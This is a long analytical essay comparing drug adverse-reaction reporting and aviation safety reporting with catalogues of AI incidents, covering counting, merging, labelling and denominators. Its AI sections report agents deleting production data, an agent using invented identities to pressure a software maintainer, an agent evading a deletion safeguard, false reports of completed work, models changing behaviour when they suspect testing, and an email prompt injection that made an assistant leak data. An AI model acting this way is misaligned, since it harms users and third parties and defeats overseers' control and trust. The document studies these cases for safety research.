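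His reasons for believing a report are at least as useful as his totals. He considered the most satisfactory to be rechallenge, which means giving the drug again, by chance or on purpose, and seeing whether the reaction returns. Five of the 14 convincing reports in the second group included a rechallenge. Eight others fitted what was already known about the drug. The last described five patients with a very rare syndrome who had all taken degraded tetracycline, which is also rare, so coincidence was hardly plausible.

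The 12 unverified reports fall into two groups. Eight each described a single patient with a rare condition, mostly a blood disorder, and nobody had published another case with the same drug. Each might be a false alarm or a real reaction that almost never happens. The other four described common problems, such as hair loss in women on the pill, that many people would have had anyway, so more anecdotes can't show whether the drug was the cause. The 1963 report that oral contraceptives could cause heart attacks was correct, but it took seven years to verify and 13 to win general acceptance.

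A later study, published by Yoon Loke and colleagues in the *British Medical Journal* in 2006, gives a much gloomier picture. It looked for later research on 63 suspected drug reactions that five journals had reported in 1997. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) summarises the results. After almost six years, 52 of the 63 (83%) had received no detailed evaluation. Controlled studies supported the suspicion in three cases (5%). The other eight had some follow-up but no such support, though this does not prove the suspicions false. One drug reference work had nevertheless added the suspected reaction to its entries for 15 of the drugs, although only one of these 15 reactions had been confirmed.

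The two studies' figures, 74% and 5%, seem to disagree mostly because they measure different things. Venning accepted a report if its own evidence was good enough, while Loke's team required later research. The closest comparison to Loke's 5% is the seven of Venning's 47 reports (15%) that later evidence verified, and those had three times as long to accumulate it. Neither study found many of the reports to be wrong, but nobody had checked most of the suspicions in Loke's study.

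The 2006 study concluded that case reports are of limited value. Russmann (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do*, replied that it had judged them by the wrong standard. Case reports exist to raise suspicions with little effort, he argued, so the right test is whether most important reactions first come to light through them. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, suggests that they do. It traced 18 important reactions back to their discovery and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdote. Brewer (1999) cites a comparison in which follow-up studies of three new drugs detected no new reactions, while doctors' spontaneous reports revealed new ones for two of the three.

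Russmann is right about what reports are for, but a suspicion that nobody checks is of little use to a patient, and he agreed that more effort should go into follow-up. Confirming a suspicion is also quite different work from raising one. *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. IV* (Venning, 1983), the last part of the same series, found that formal verification of the 18 reactions came mainly from case-control studies. These start with people who have the condition, find similar people who don't, and compare what drugs they took. Where there was no such study, the most useful evidence was rechallenge and signs that higher doses did more harm.

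### Signals without a denominator

Drug regulators receive far too many reports to investigate each one in depth. The World Health Organization's database alone collates reports from 150 countries. Regulators know how many reports name a drug and a reaction, but the reports don't reveal how many people took the drug, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Instead, analysts check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug. This is called disproportionality analysis, and one common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

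PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports on the drug that name the reaction, and b is the number that don't. c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. In an invented example, 20 of 200 reports on one drug name liver failure, and so do 100 of 10,000 reports on all other drugs. The shares are 10% and 1%, so the ratio is 10.

A ratio of 10 is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. It doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely, because the formula uses counts of reports and leaves out how many people took the drug. The ratio would be 10 whether the 20 cases occurred among 2,000 users or two million.

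The ratio can also change while the drug's effects stay the same. If a newspaper story prompts doctors to report another 20 cases of liver failure that they would otherwise have ignored, 40 of 220 reports are of liver failure and the ratio rises to about 18. If doctors instead send in 800 reports of a harmless rash that the drug also causes, liver failure falls to 20 of 1,000 reports and the ratio drops to 2. The patients may also have had weak livers before they took the drug, which would produce a high ratio even if the drug were harmless.

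More elaborate statistics help only a little. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event signals associated with seven Alzheimer's drugs* used the PRR with three other measures and still warned that such signals can't establish a cause. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* tries to derive upper and lower limits on the risk itself, but it has to assume that nobody reports an episode twice and that every report describes a real one. It acknowledges that both assumptions are unrealistic.

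Follow-up is even rarer for these signals than for case reports. Loke and colleagues (2024) found 56 new suspected reactions to 24 drugs in analyses published from 2017 to 2021. They found no study that confirmed any of these reactions, and one that found no link for the reaction it examined. Regulators may have done unpublished work on some, and there had been only a couple of years to follow up the newest signals. But Loke and colleagues also point out how easy the signals are to produce. Anyone can run hundreds of comparisons with a free database and an online calculator, with no hypothesis in mind, and publish the ones that come out high. The danger of finding chance patterns in old cases is greatest here, because testing a signal takes a proper study, which is far more work than finding one.

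### Confidential reporting in aviation

The best-known collection of reports in aviation began with a near miss in the United States in the mid-1970s. An airline crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and barely missed a mountain. Their airline quickly warned its own pilots, but nobody warned the other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. Six weeks after the near miss, a crew from another airline made the same mistake and hit the mountain. Investigators of the crash then discovered the earlier incident.

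The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, launched a reporting scheme in 1975. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the scheme had received no reports after six months. Pilots were presumably reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that can punish them. The pilots' union insisted that someone else should receive the reports and suggested the space agency NASA. In 1976 NASA and the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs and the FAA largely pays for.

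Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report anything they consider unsafe to ASRS. A safety analyst with aviation experience reads each report and removes whatever could identify the sender. Under a regulation quoted by NASA (2016), the FAA may not use the report to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. According to the aviation magazine Flying, someone who files within ten days can also gain immunity from FAA enforcement for a minor violation. Pilots who have just broken a rule therefore have a selfish reason to describe how it happened.

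ASRS doesn't check whether the reports are true. If they suggest a hazard, it sends an alert to an organisation that can investigate and act. NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, gives totals of over 2.3 million reports and over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. These figures don't measure how many accidents the system has prevented. NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, quotes Linda Connell, then the director of ASRS, who credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule. The rule forbids crews from doing or discussing anything unnecessary at critical stages of a flight. Connell was not a neutral judge, but a rule based on many reports of small mistakes is the kind of result one would hope for from such a system.

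NASA (2017) describes ASRS as a system for "hypothesis generation" and for picking up weak signals, and says it is not a "Big Data" system. Russmann defended the same modest aim for case reports.

### Collecting too much and investigating too little

Hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation, but the safety psychologist Carl Macrae thinks they copied the wrong part. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2015), he argues that "we collect too much and do too little". Aviation had investigated serious accidents for decades before it built its reporting systems. Healthcare had no comparable history, so it built databases and then tried to fill them.

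At the time, England's national system held 1.7 million incidents, about a fifth of them falls. Hospitals learn nothing new from most falls and could count them more simply. Macrae adds that if staff keep reporting the same kind of event, they are probably good at reporting and the organisation is bad at learning. If reports drop, care may have become safer, or staff may have grown tired of reporting.

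He doesn't mind that reports are biased. If a warning about one hazard leads people to notice and report more examples of it, the figures become useless as statistics, but investigators get more to work with. He also sees little point in asking for long, detailed reports, since early accounts are often wrong and the investigation will supply the details.

A research group that had analysed over 50,000 free-text reports from English and Welsh general practice replied in *Opportunities for incident reporting*. It agreed that collecting more reports is not a solution in itself, but saw value in seeking them from particular professions. This doesn't really conflict with Macrae, who also wanted people to ask for specific kinds of report. His main complaint is hard to dismiss, especially given the 83% of suspected drug reactions that nobody followed up. Anyone who builds a catalogue of AI incidents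 should plan for investigators as well as storage.

### What carries over to AI

The thalidomide story suggests that a collection of AI failures is likely to catch the kinds that almost never happen otherwise. People notice a Russian answer to an English question at once, as they noticed babies born without limbs. If a model gives slightly worse medical advice than its predecessor, each wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake, just as a heart attack caused by the pill looks like any other, and only a comparison of rates would reveal the change.

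Researchers who study language models have a great advantage over doctors, who can seldom rechallenge a patient deliberately because it may cause harm. Anyone with access to the model can rerun the lifeboat prompt a thousand times. If, hypothetically, 12 of the answers were in Russian, the failure rate on that prompt would be about 1.2%. Drug regulators can't calculate such a rate from their reports alone, because the reports don't show how many people took the drug.

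Failures of agents are harder to rerun. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a long session, and a faithful rerun would need copies of the database, the tools and the conversation from just before the deletion. But some cases are convincing without a rerun. Aronson and Hauben (2006) argue in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* that certain adverse drug reactions are like this. Similarly, a complete log that contains the deletion command is good evidence of what the agent did, though not of why it did it.

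Doctors have more time to verify a case report than AI developers do. A drug remains the same molecule for decades, so Venning could wait 18 years for more evidence. A developer may replace a model within months, before anyone has reported a second case. One drug in Venning's set, the antidepressant phenoxypropazine, left the market because of suspected liver damage, and after that nobody could verify the suspicion. Losing the chance to verify a report is exceptional for drugs but may well be normal for language models.

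The phenoxypropazine case also suggests a partial remedy. Venning found the report convincing because five chemically related drugs had already caused liver damage. Similarly, a single report of a failure in a new model deserves more belief if several of the developer's earlier models have shown the same failure. Models have no chemical structure to compare, so people would have to rerun the old prompts on each new version to find out which failures persist.

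Macrae's argument against detailed reports is weaker for AI models because they are in use for only a short time. An investigator can usually go back to a hospital ward and interview the staff, but if the developer has withdrawn a model and its weights are secret, the report may be all that outsiders have.

ASRS's protections are harder to transfer to AI. They work because the pilot who made the mistake is the person who knows about it and fears punishment. A chatbot's user often has nothing to fear, while the company that holds the logs may fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Immunity for an engineer who reports a fault would be fairly close to the aviation model, but immunity for the company would be a much larger concession, because the company also decides whether to release the system.

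Removing personal details is also riskier for AI reports than for pilots' reports. A near miss is just as instructive without the pilot's name, but a language model may respond differently if someone changes a name, place or date in the prompt. An analyst who edits a prompt to protect its author should run both versions and record whether the failure still occurs.

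## Building incident catalogues from news reports and public transcripts

AI has no counterpart to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted scheme for collecting near misses with AI systems. People who study AI incidents therefore rely mostly on published material such as news stories, court records, security advisories and screenshots on social media. To turn this material into a catalogue, they have to decide where to look, what to include, which reports to merge and how to label the result. These decisions can change the number of incidents counted by a factor of ten or more, even if the AI systems don't change.

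### Finding reports

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, takes most of its material from the press. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident and which other reports belong with it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also relies on news and groups articles by event. AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is a hand-curated list drawn from public sources. MIT's AI Incident Tracker relabels the AI Incident Database's entries, so it lacks any event missing from the database.

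Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched more widely, but only for failures of autonomous systems, including AI agents, which act through tools such as a browser or a command line. They searched 17 channels, including existing incident databases, security advisories, companies' own disclosures, academic demonstrations, court records and the press.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that databases built on news contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms. News outlets would probably cover a deleted company database but not a chatbot that gives slightly worse tax advice to a million people. Companies' automated monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

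### Deciding what qualifies

The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harm as well as proven harm, so its editors don't have to wait for a court or an engineer to confirm a case. But some reports describe a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors knew of no case in which the system had misidentified someone, so the reports stayed in a queue. One could argue, however, that the system's existence violates privacy and is therefore already an incident.

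McGregor and colleagues proposed a second category for such reports, the "issue", meaning alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. An issue is much the same as the OECD's "hazard". Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, expected "hazard" to become the dominant term and planned to align the two.

Kumar and colleagues include both harmful events and demonstrations of a weakness in their registry, and label each entry accordingly. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data. Nobody documented harm to a customer, so the registry lists this as a demonstrated capability, while it lists Replit's deletion of a live database as realised harm. Every entry needs a working link to a source and a word-for-word quotation reporting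 the event, which shows that somebody made the claim but not that it is true.

| Catalogue | Source | One entry is | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Mostly the press; editors review each report | An incident, with its reports attached | Alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system |
| OECD monitor | News articles grouped by event | An incident or a hazard | Actual harm, or a circumstance that could plausibly lead to it |
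| AIAAIC | Public sources, curated by hand | An incident or a controversy | A public event that causes or could cause harm |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | An incident with new labels | Same as the AI Incident Database |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of public source | An event, a campaign or a vulnerability | A failure specific to agents, with a link and a quotation |

The AI Incident Database grew from just over 300 incidents in late 2022 to more than 750 in 2024. The Agent Incident Registry held 487 records on 5 September 2026. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the news-based databases together hold thousands of incidents. Size is a poor way to compare catalogues, however. For 2025, their search for self-harm cases found 77 entries in the OECD monitor and 12 in the AI Incident Database. Removing duplicates and composite accounts from the 77 left three individual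 cases.

### Merging duplicates and numbering repeats

Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidates. They looked for pairs that had similar titles or shared an identifier, source, quotation, or company and date, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging removed 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. They kept a list of which candidates went into each record so that anyone who disagrees with a merge can undo it. Each incident is one record regardless of how many people it affected, so a campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as an agent failure that disrupted one person's afternoon.

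Repeated failures of the same system pose a different problem. If editors have to investigate and label each repeat, they will soon run out of time. If they leave repeats out, the database loses information about how often the failure happens. McGregor and colleagues' solution is the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harm and the same AI system as one already in the database. If a checkpoint camera misidentified a Palestinian, that would be an incident, and each later misidentification by the same system would be a variant. The label AIID:900.5, for example, would mean variant 5 of incident 900 in the AI Incident Database.

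Variants let a reader count the different failures in a catalogue separately from the repeats of each. But an editor can recognise a variant only by knowing what caused both events, and public reports often lack the technical details needed to establish this. Paeth and colleagues give the example of crashes involving the same model of car, where one car may have braked for no reason and another may have misread a road sign.

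The same editors describe incidents with no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm began to influence decisions. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Editors could record the scandal as a single incident or as a separate incident for each family.

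Other harms have no identifiable victim. YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted an election's result. Perhaps no single viewer suffered harm, but the editors included the case because they consider the effect on society harmful. They admit that such incidents are the hardest to analyse and compare.

### Labelling harm, cause and doubt

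The AI Incident Database lets outside groups add their own labels so that people can search incidents by type. One of these groups, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. Revising the definitions repeatedly reduced disagreement between the people applying them but didn't eliminate it, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differ.

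The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy classifies the causes of incidents by recording what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential" and include the passage that supports it and their reasoning. Readers can therefore choose to count only the known causes, and experts can later change a label from "potential" to "known". The taxonomy does not cover a convincing fake video that someone made on purpose, because the software did what its user wanted. MIT's labels record whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional and when it happened, and sort incidents into seven domains of risk.

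By 2024 annotators had applied the harm labels to 214 incidents and the cause labels to 188, each about a quarter of the database. Any count of causes therefore covers only a subset of incidents, and how the annotators chose that subset could affect the result.

Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy based on the technologies in use before transformers, the design behind current language models, would put most of today's incidents under "other". Changing the categories fixes this but breaks comparisons with earlier years. Cataloguers can deal with this by storing the evidence separately from the labels and numbering each version of the labels, so that they can relabel old cases. Kumar and colleagues do roughly this, with permanent record numbers that they never reuse.

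Readers also have to take much of their registry's labelling on trust. One curator made or settled the original labels, and a second person checked all 487 records while looking at the curator's answers. This check catches slips, but it can't show whether two people working separately would agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives the company an interest in how alarming the registry looks. When they froze the data, there was not yet an independent process for correcting records.

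### Nineteen actions or one incident

The *Incident Report* (August 2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes unauthorised actions that AI agents took against real people and organisations during testing at AISI in July 2026. The agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, with access to the open internet and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

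The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The total therefore depends on whether one counts actions, runs or models.

| Unit | Count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 19 | No natural total |
| Run | 10 | 122 (8%) |
| Model | 2 | 7 (29%) |
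| Test campaign | 1 | Unknown |

All of these counts are correct, but they suit different purposes. The number of actions might help someone estimate how much work it takes to clean up after such an event. Estimating how often an agent misbehaves requires the number of runs, because each run either contains misbehaviour or doesn't, whereas an agent can take any number of actions. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and that most came from one sustained line of activity.

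The models also had different numbers of runs. Mythos 5 took 89% of the actions but had only 35% of the runs. Assuming that each run used one model, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models did not misbehave in any of their 44 runs, an average of about nine each. That is weak evidence in their favour, since a model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would still complete nine runs without misbehaving about 39% of the time.

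The ten runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. If the first agent had left nothing behind, fewer runs might have gone wrong. In some runs, errors in the task instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. The 8% rate therefore applies to this set of models and instructions with these filters off, and is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

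The same events would look different in each catalogue. Under the OECD's definition they are probably a hazard, because nobody was harmed. The AI Incident Database counts near harm, so its editors could record one incident for Mythos 5, with several variants, and a separate one for GPT-5.6 Sol, because a variant has to involve the same system. The Agent Incident Registry would probably have one record, and a catalogue that excludes tests would have none.

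### Searching X for scheming

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, built a catalogue of incidents that mostly never reach the news. They searched X (formerly Twitter) for screenshots and shared links in which users showed what an AI system had done. The catalogue covers scheming, which is both disobedient and covert, and "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only one of the two, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction to stop.

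Their pipeline had four stages:

1. They collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions told it to keep borderline cases, and 183,420 posts (5.4%) passed.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts, including the text in their images, and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
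4. They merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

"Transcripts" is a generous term for the 183,420 posts described that way in the paper's abstract. They passed a deliberately loose filter, and fewer than one in 200 scored 5.

A score of 5 means that the post provides clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and that a mundane explanation is less plausible. The evidence may still be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. A score of 7 requires evidence that would concern a sceptical expert. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would have cut the total to 182, and raising it to 7 would have cut it to 30.

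Much therefore depends on how well Claude Opus 4.6 performs as a judge model, the model that decides whether another model's answer shows a given behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested nine candidates on 52 posts that two human experts had also scored. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, the experts scored 0.70 with each other and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their consensus. It was also the most consistent candidate when scoring the same post again.

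These are good results, but 52 hand-picked posts can't reveal a small rate of false alarms. If the judge model wrongly gave a 5 to 0.3% of the 183,420 posts, it would produce about 550 false reports, well over half of the 895. At that rate, the experts' posts would most likely contain no such error. Reading a random sample of the posts that scored exactly 5 would be a better check, since nearly three-quarters of the incidents have that score.

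Software merged posts about the same incident in two steps. It first grouped posts whose summaries used similar words, which turned 895 posts into 809 groups. It then joined groups within 60 days of each other if they involved the same product and type of action and had at least slightly similar wording, which left 690 groups. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop, accounted for 112 of the posts. But the software also merged six unrelated cases in which Claude deleted somebody's data. A final review of every group with three or more posts separated these cases and made a few other corrections, which raised the total by eight incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this review manual, although they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

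In at least one correction, the review seems to have gone too far by splitting five posts about Replit into five incidents. According to the paper, two of the posts report the deletion of the same production database, and two others report the same erased codebase. The fifth is a round-up of destructive actions by several companies' agents. The database deletion is evidently the one from July 2025, three months before the collection period began. A few mistakes like this hardly matter in a total of 698, but they show that the catalogue counts incidents by the date of the post rather than the date of the event.

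In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later released the agent's standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour. In other cases, an agent falsely claimed to have saved files, or found another way to delete files after a safeguard had blocked it. For months, the chatbot Grok told one user about ticket numbers and review queues that did not exist.

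Most of the harm was small or reversible. The worst losses included a drive full of family photographs and a company's production systems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that incompetence may explain these losses better than scheming does. An agent could wipe a whole drive just by misreading an instruction to "clear the cache".

Theory also shaped their search. They chose its 175 base terms to match ideas about misalignment and concealment, and told the judge model to reject ordinary errors and garbled output, so the Russian answer to the lifeboat question would presumably have scored 0 or 1. The posts still suggested hypotheses that the search wasn't designed to find. In several, a model in ordinary use wrongly concluded that it was being tested and adjusted its answers. An experimenter could now check whether that belief makes a model behave worse.

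### Why the monthly count rose

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their data and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts that passed the loose filter increased only by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449. Posts that combined AI with a negative reaction increased by a factor of 1.3.

It is tempting to conclude that models had become more inclined to scheme. But the number of incidents that such a search finds is roughly a product of four quantities:

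incidents found = uses × failures per use × share of failures posted × share of posts detected

Only the rate of failures per use shows how the models behave. If agent use tripled between the first month and the last, and users who saw a failure became 60% more likely to post it, the number of posted failures would rise to 4.8 times its starting level (3 × 1.6) with no change in the models. These figures are invented, but both seem plausible for a period when agents were spreading quickly.

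General discussion of AI cannot fully explain the rise, because that discussion grew much more slowly. According to statistical tests, the rise is also very unlikely to be a fluke. A change in scoring standards is not a good explanation either, since the same judge model scored the posts from every month.

The strongest rival explanation is probably that people used agents more. OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, and several companies released new coding models in the following months. Agents can do damage that a chatbot without tools can't, such as wiping a hard drive. As people moved from chatbots to agents, a larger share of their complaints would have been about something the system did, with a log as evidence. This would also explain why the share of filtered posts that scored 5 or more tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. The comparison with the 1.7-fold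 rise doesn't rule this out, because it adjusts for the number of posts but not for how much work people gave to agents.

A greater willingness to post could have had a similar effect. After 112 posts about one set of deleted emails, other users knew that such failures interested people and were worth a screenshot. The merging step reduces the 112 posts to one incident, but it can't remove the separate incidents that other people reported because they had read about that one. One could check for this by seeing whether new reports cluster in the weeks after a famous case, and whether many of them describe events from months earlier.

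Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that use, reporting habits and the models' tendencies could each have contributed, and that their method can't separate these causes. A company could largely separate them by counting failures per thousand sessions of one unchanged model over several months. If that rate stayed flat while posts about the model multiplied, the increase would probably come from more use or a greater tendency to post. Rerunning October's tasks on March's models would show whether newer models fail more often.

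### Selection bias and missing denominators

Selection bias distorts comparisons within a catalogue as well as totals. In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues looked at the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Assistants with little autonomy caused realised harm in 8% of their records, and fully autonomous agents in 54%. Because of selection bias, this difference may not mean that autonomy makes agents about seven times as dangerous.

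Most of this difference probably comes from how the cases became public. Security researchers report weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and only five of the registry's 285 records from such disclosures and from research demonstrations involved realised harm. Of the other 202 records, which came from attacks in real use and from failures without an attacker, 179 involved realised harm. The assistants' records were mostly researchers' reports, while more than half of the autonomous agents' records came from real use. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full registry so that every group had the same mix of sources, the figures were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. They warn that some of the groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the reweighting is enough to show that the original comparison is unreliable.

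A single prolific source can have a similar influence. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records. Excluding it raises the overall share with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The overlap between sources also can't be used to estimate how many events they all missed, because nobody sampled them at random. Any estimate of unseen kinds of failure therefore needs better data.

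Like the drug reports behind the proportional reporting ratio, public catalogues lack a denominator. People who post on X don't report the sessions that went well, so the total number of sessions is unknown. AISI could calculate a rate because it knew about all 122 runs, including the 112 in which nothing went wrong.

Mengesha and colleagues used the number of ChatGPT users, ChatGPT's market share and the share of users who mention suicidal plans to estimate how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They arrived at about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number of conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of bad responses would thus have fallen from 60% to 33%, while matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve over the same period.

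The estimate rests on bold assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues take the rates of bad responses from OpenAI's tests on particularly challenging conversations and apply them to all such conversations and to every company's chatbot. The true rate in 2024 was probably well below 60%. The direction of the change is more believable than its size, though they are cautious about the direction too. Their simulation gives a probability of about 59% that use rose while harm per conversation fell, 10% that both rose, and 32% that the data are inconclusive.

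### Causes that a screenshot cannot show

Reports often prove that a failure happened without giving enough detail to explain it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides possible causes into three groups. System factors include the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information that reaches the agent. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and usually result from factors in the other two groups.

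Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that normally bases its advice on a customer's past orders. Sometimes a limit on the number of requests stops it from seeing the orders, so it gives generic advice. If the customer posted a screenshot, readers would see only the poor advice and might blame the model. The log of the failed request would immediately show the cause. The researchers want developers to keep such logs, along with documentation of the system and its tools, and to give investigators access on request. Public databases seldom include these records, partly because the logs can contain private information.

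Investigators with full access to a system's records may still be unable to explain an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI found the cause hard to identify, and suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial were harmful in combination. AISI had the records of all its runs and still couldn't determine when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

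A catalogue can show test designers what they have left out, even before anyone knows what causes the failures. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a test set of 1,054 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions in the material that an agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, such as agents that ran destructive commands on their own initiative, and 87 of them did real harm. An agent could pass all 1,054 cases without being tested for failures of this kind. The comparison covers only one test set and can't establish how common the omission is. But it doesn't require a count of total agent use or a theory of why the failures happened, and designers could write new cases from the 92 records straight away.

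### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reports could supply some of the missing logs and denominators, but the existing laws are narrow. The EU's AI Act covers only serious incidents that cause actual harm, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Article 73 of the Act sets deadlines of two days for infrastructure disruptions, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE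 Act adopts California's definition and applies from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues write that none of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, and that no other jurisdiction had an AI-specific reporting scheme as of May 2026.

The events at AISI would probably fall outside all three laws. They caused no known harm, so they don't meet the European definition. California's clause on deception covers a model that deceives its own developer, but these agents tried to deceive strangers. The public knows about the 19 actions because AISI chose to publish them.

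## Searching automatically for unusual behaviour

Catalogues built from news stories and public posts contain only failures that somebody noticed and published. Researchers can also provoke failures by having software try huge numbers of prompts on a model and keep the ones that produce bad answers. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, made WeirdChat this way and released it in July 2026. Its over 175,000 transcripts, which include the Russian answer about the lifeboat, are sorted into more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour.

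The transcripts come from six models with public weights: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. Chowdhury and colleagues looked for harm to users, inappropriate or illicit behaviour, false claims about what the model had done, harmful or illegal advice, and misinformation. They considered only behaviour that a single message can trigger, which leaves out failures that build up over a long conversation.

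### Searching for prompts

Chowdhury and colleagues used two kinds of search. The black-box search generates a large number of prompts and tests them all, using only the model's answers. The white-box search also uses the model's internals. It repeatedly changes prompts and keeps the variants that come closer to producing a particular behaviour.

When a behaviour is very rare, it is hard to tell which prompt variants are more likely to produce it. Suppose one prompt produces it once in a million answers and another once in a billion. A hundred answers to each will almost certainly not include it, so the results give no basis for preferring the first prompt. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's research, describes this lack of signal and how to get round it by sampling from a separate proposal model.

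The method comes from Transluce's 2025 report on surfacing pathological behaviours, which 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* summarises. The report introduced the propensity bound, a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's answers meet a criterion written in ordinary language. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, give a score from that report for behaviours that are either present or absent. It amounts to this inequality:

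log p(S) ≥ log q(S) + average of [log p(y) − log q(y)]

Here p(S) is the probability that the original model shows the behaviour, and q(S) is the proposal model's. The average covers the proposal model's bad answers, and p(y) and q(y) are the two models' probabilities of giving one such answer, y. In an invented example, half of the proposal model's answers show the behaviour, and the original model is a million times less likely than the proposal model to give each of them. The bound is then 0.5 × 1/1,000,000, or one in two million. The search can rank this prompt above one with a bound of one in two billion, even if the original model has never given a bad answer to either. The true probability may be much higher than the bound, because the original model may usually show the behaviour in ways that the proposal model seldom does.

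Transluce trained agents to write realistic prompts, using the bound to guide them, and tested them on Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The agents found ordinary-sounding messages that led models to encourage self-harm. Someone had to describe the behaviour before the agents could search for it, and the same was true of the agents that Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained for an earlier paper.

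### A judge that counted ice as self-harm

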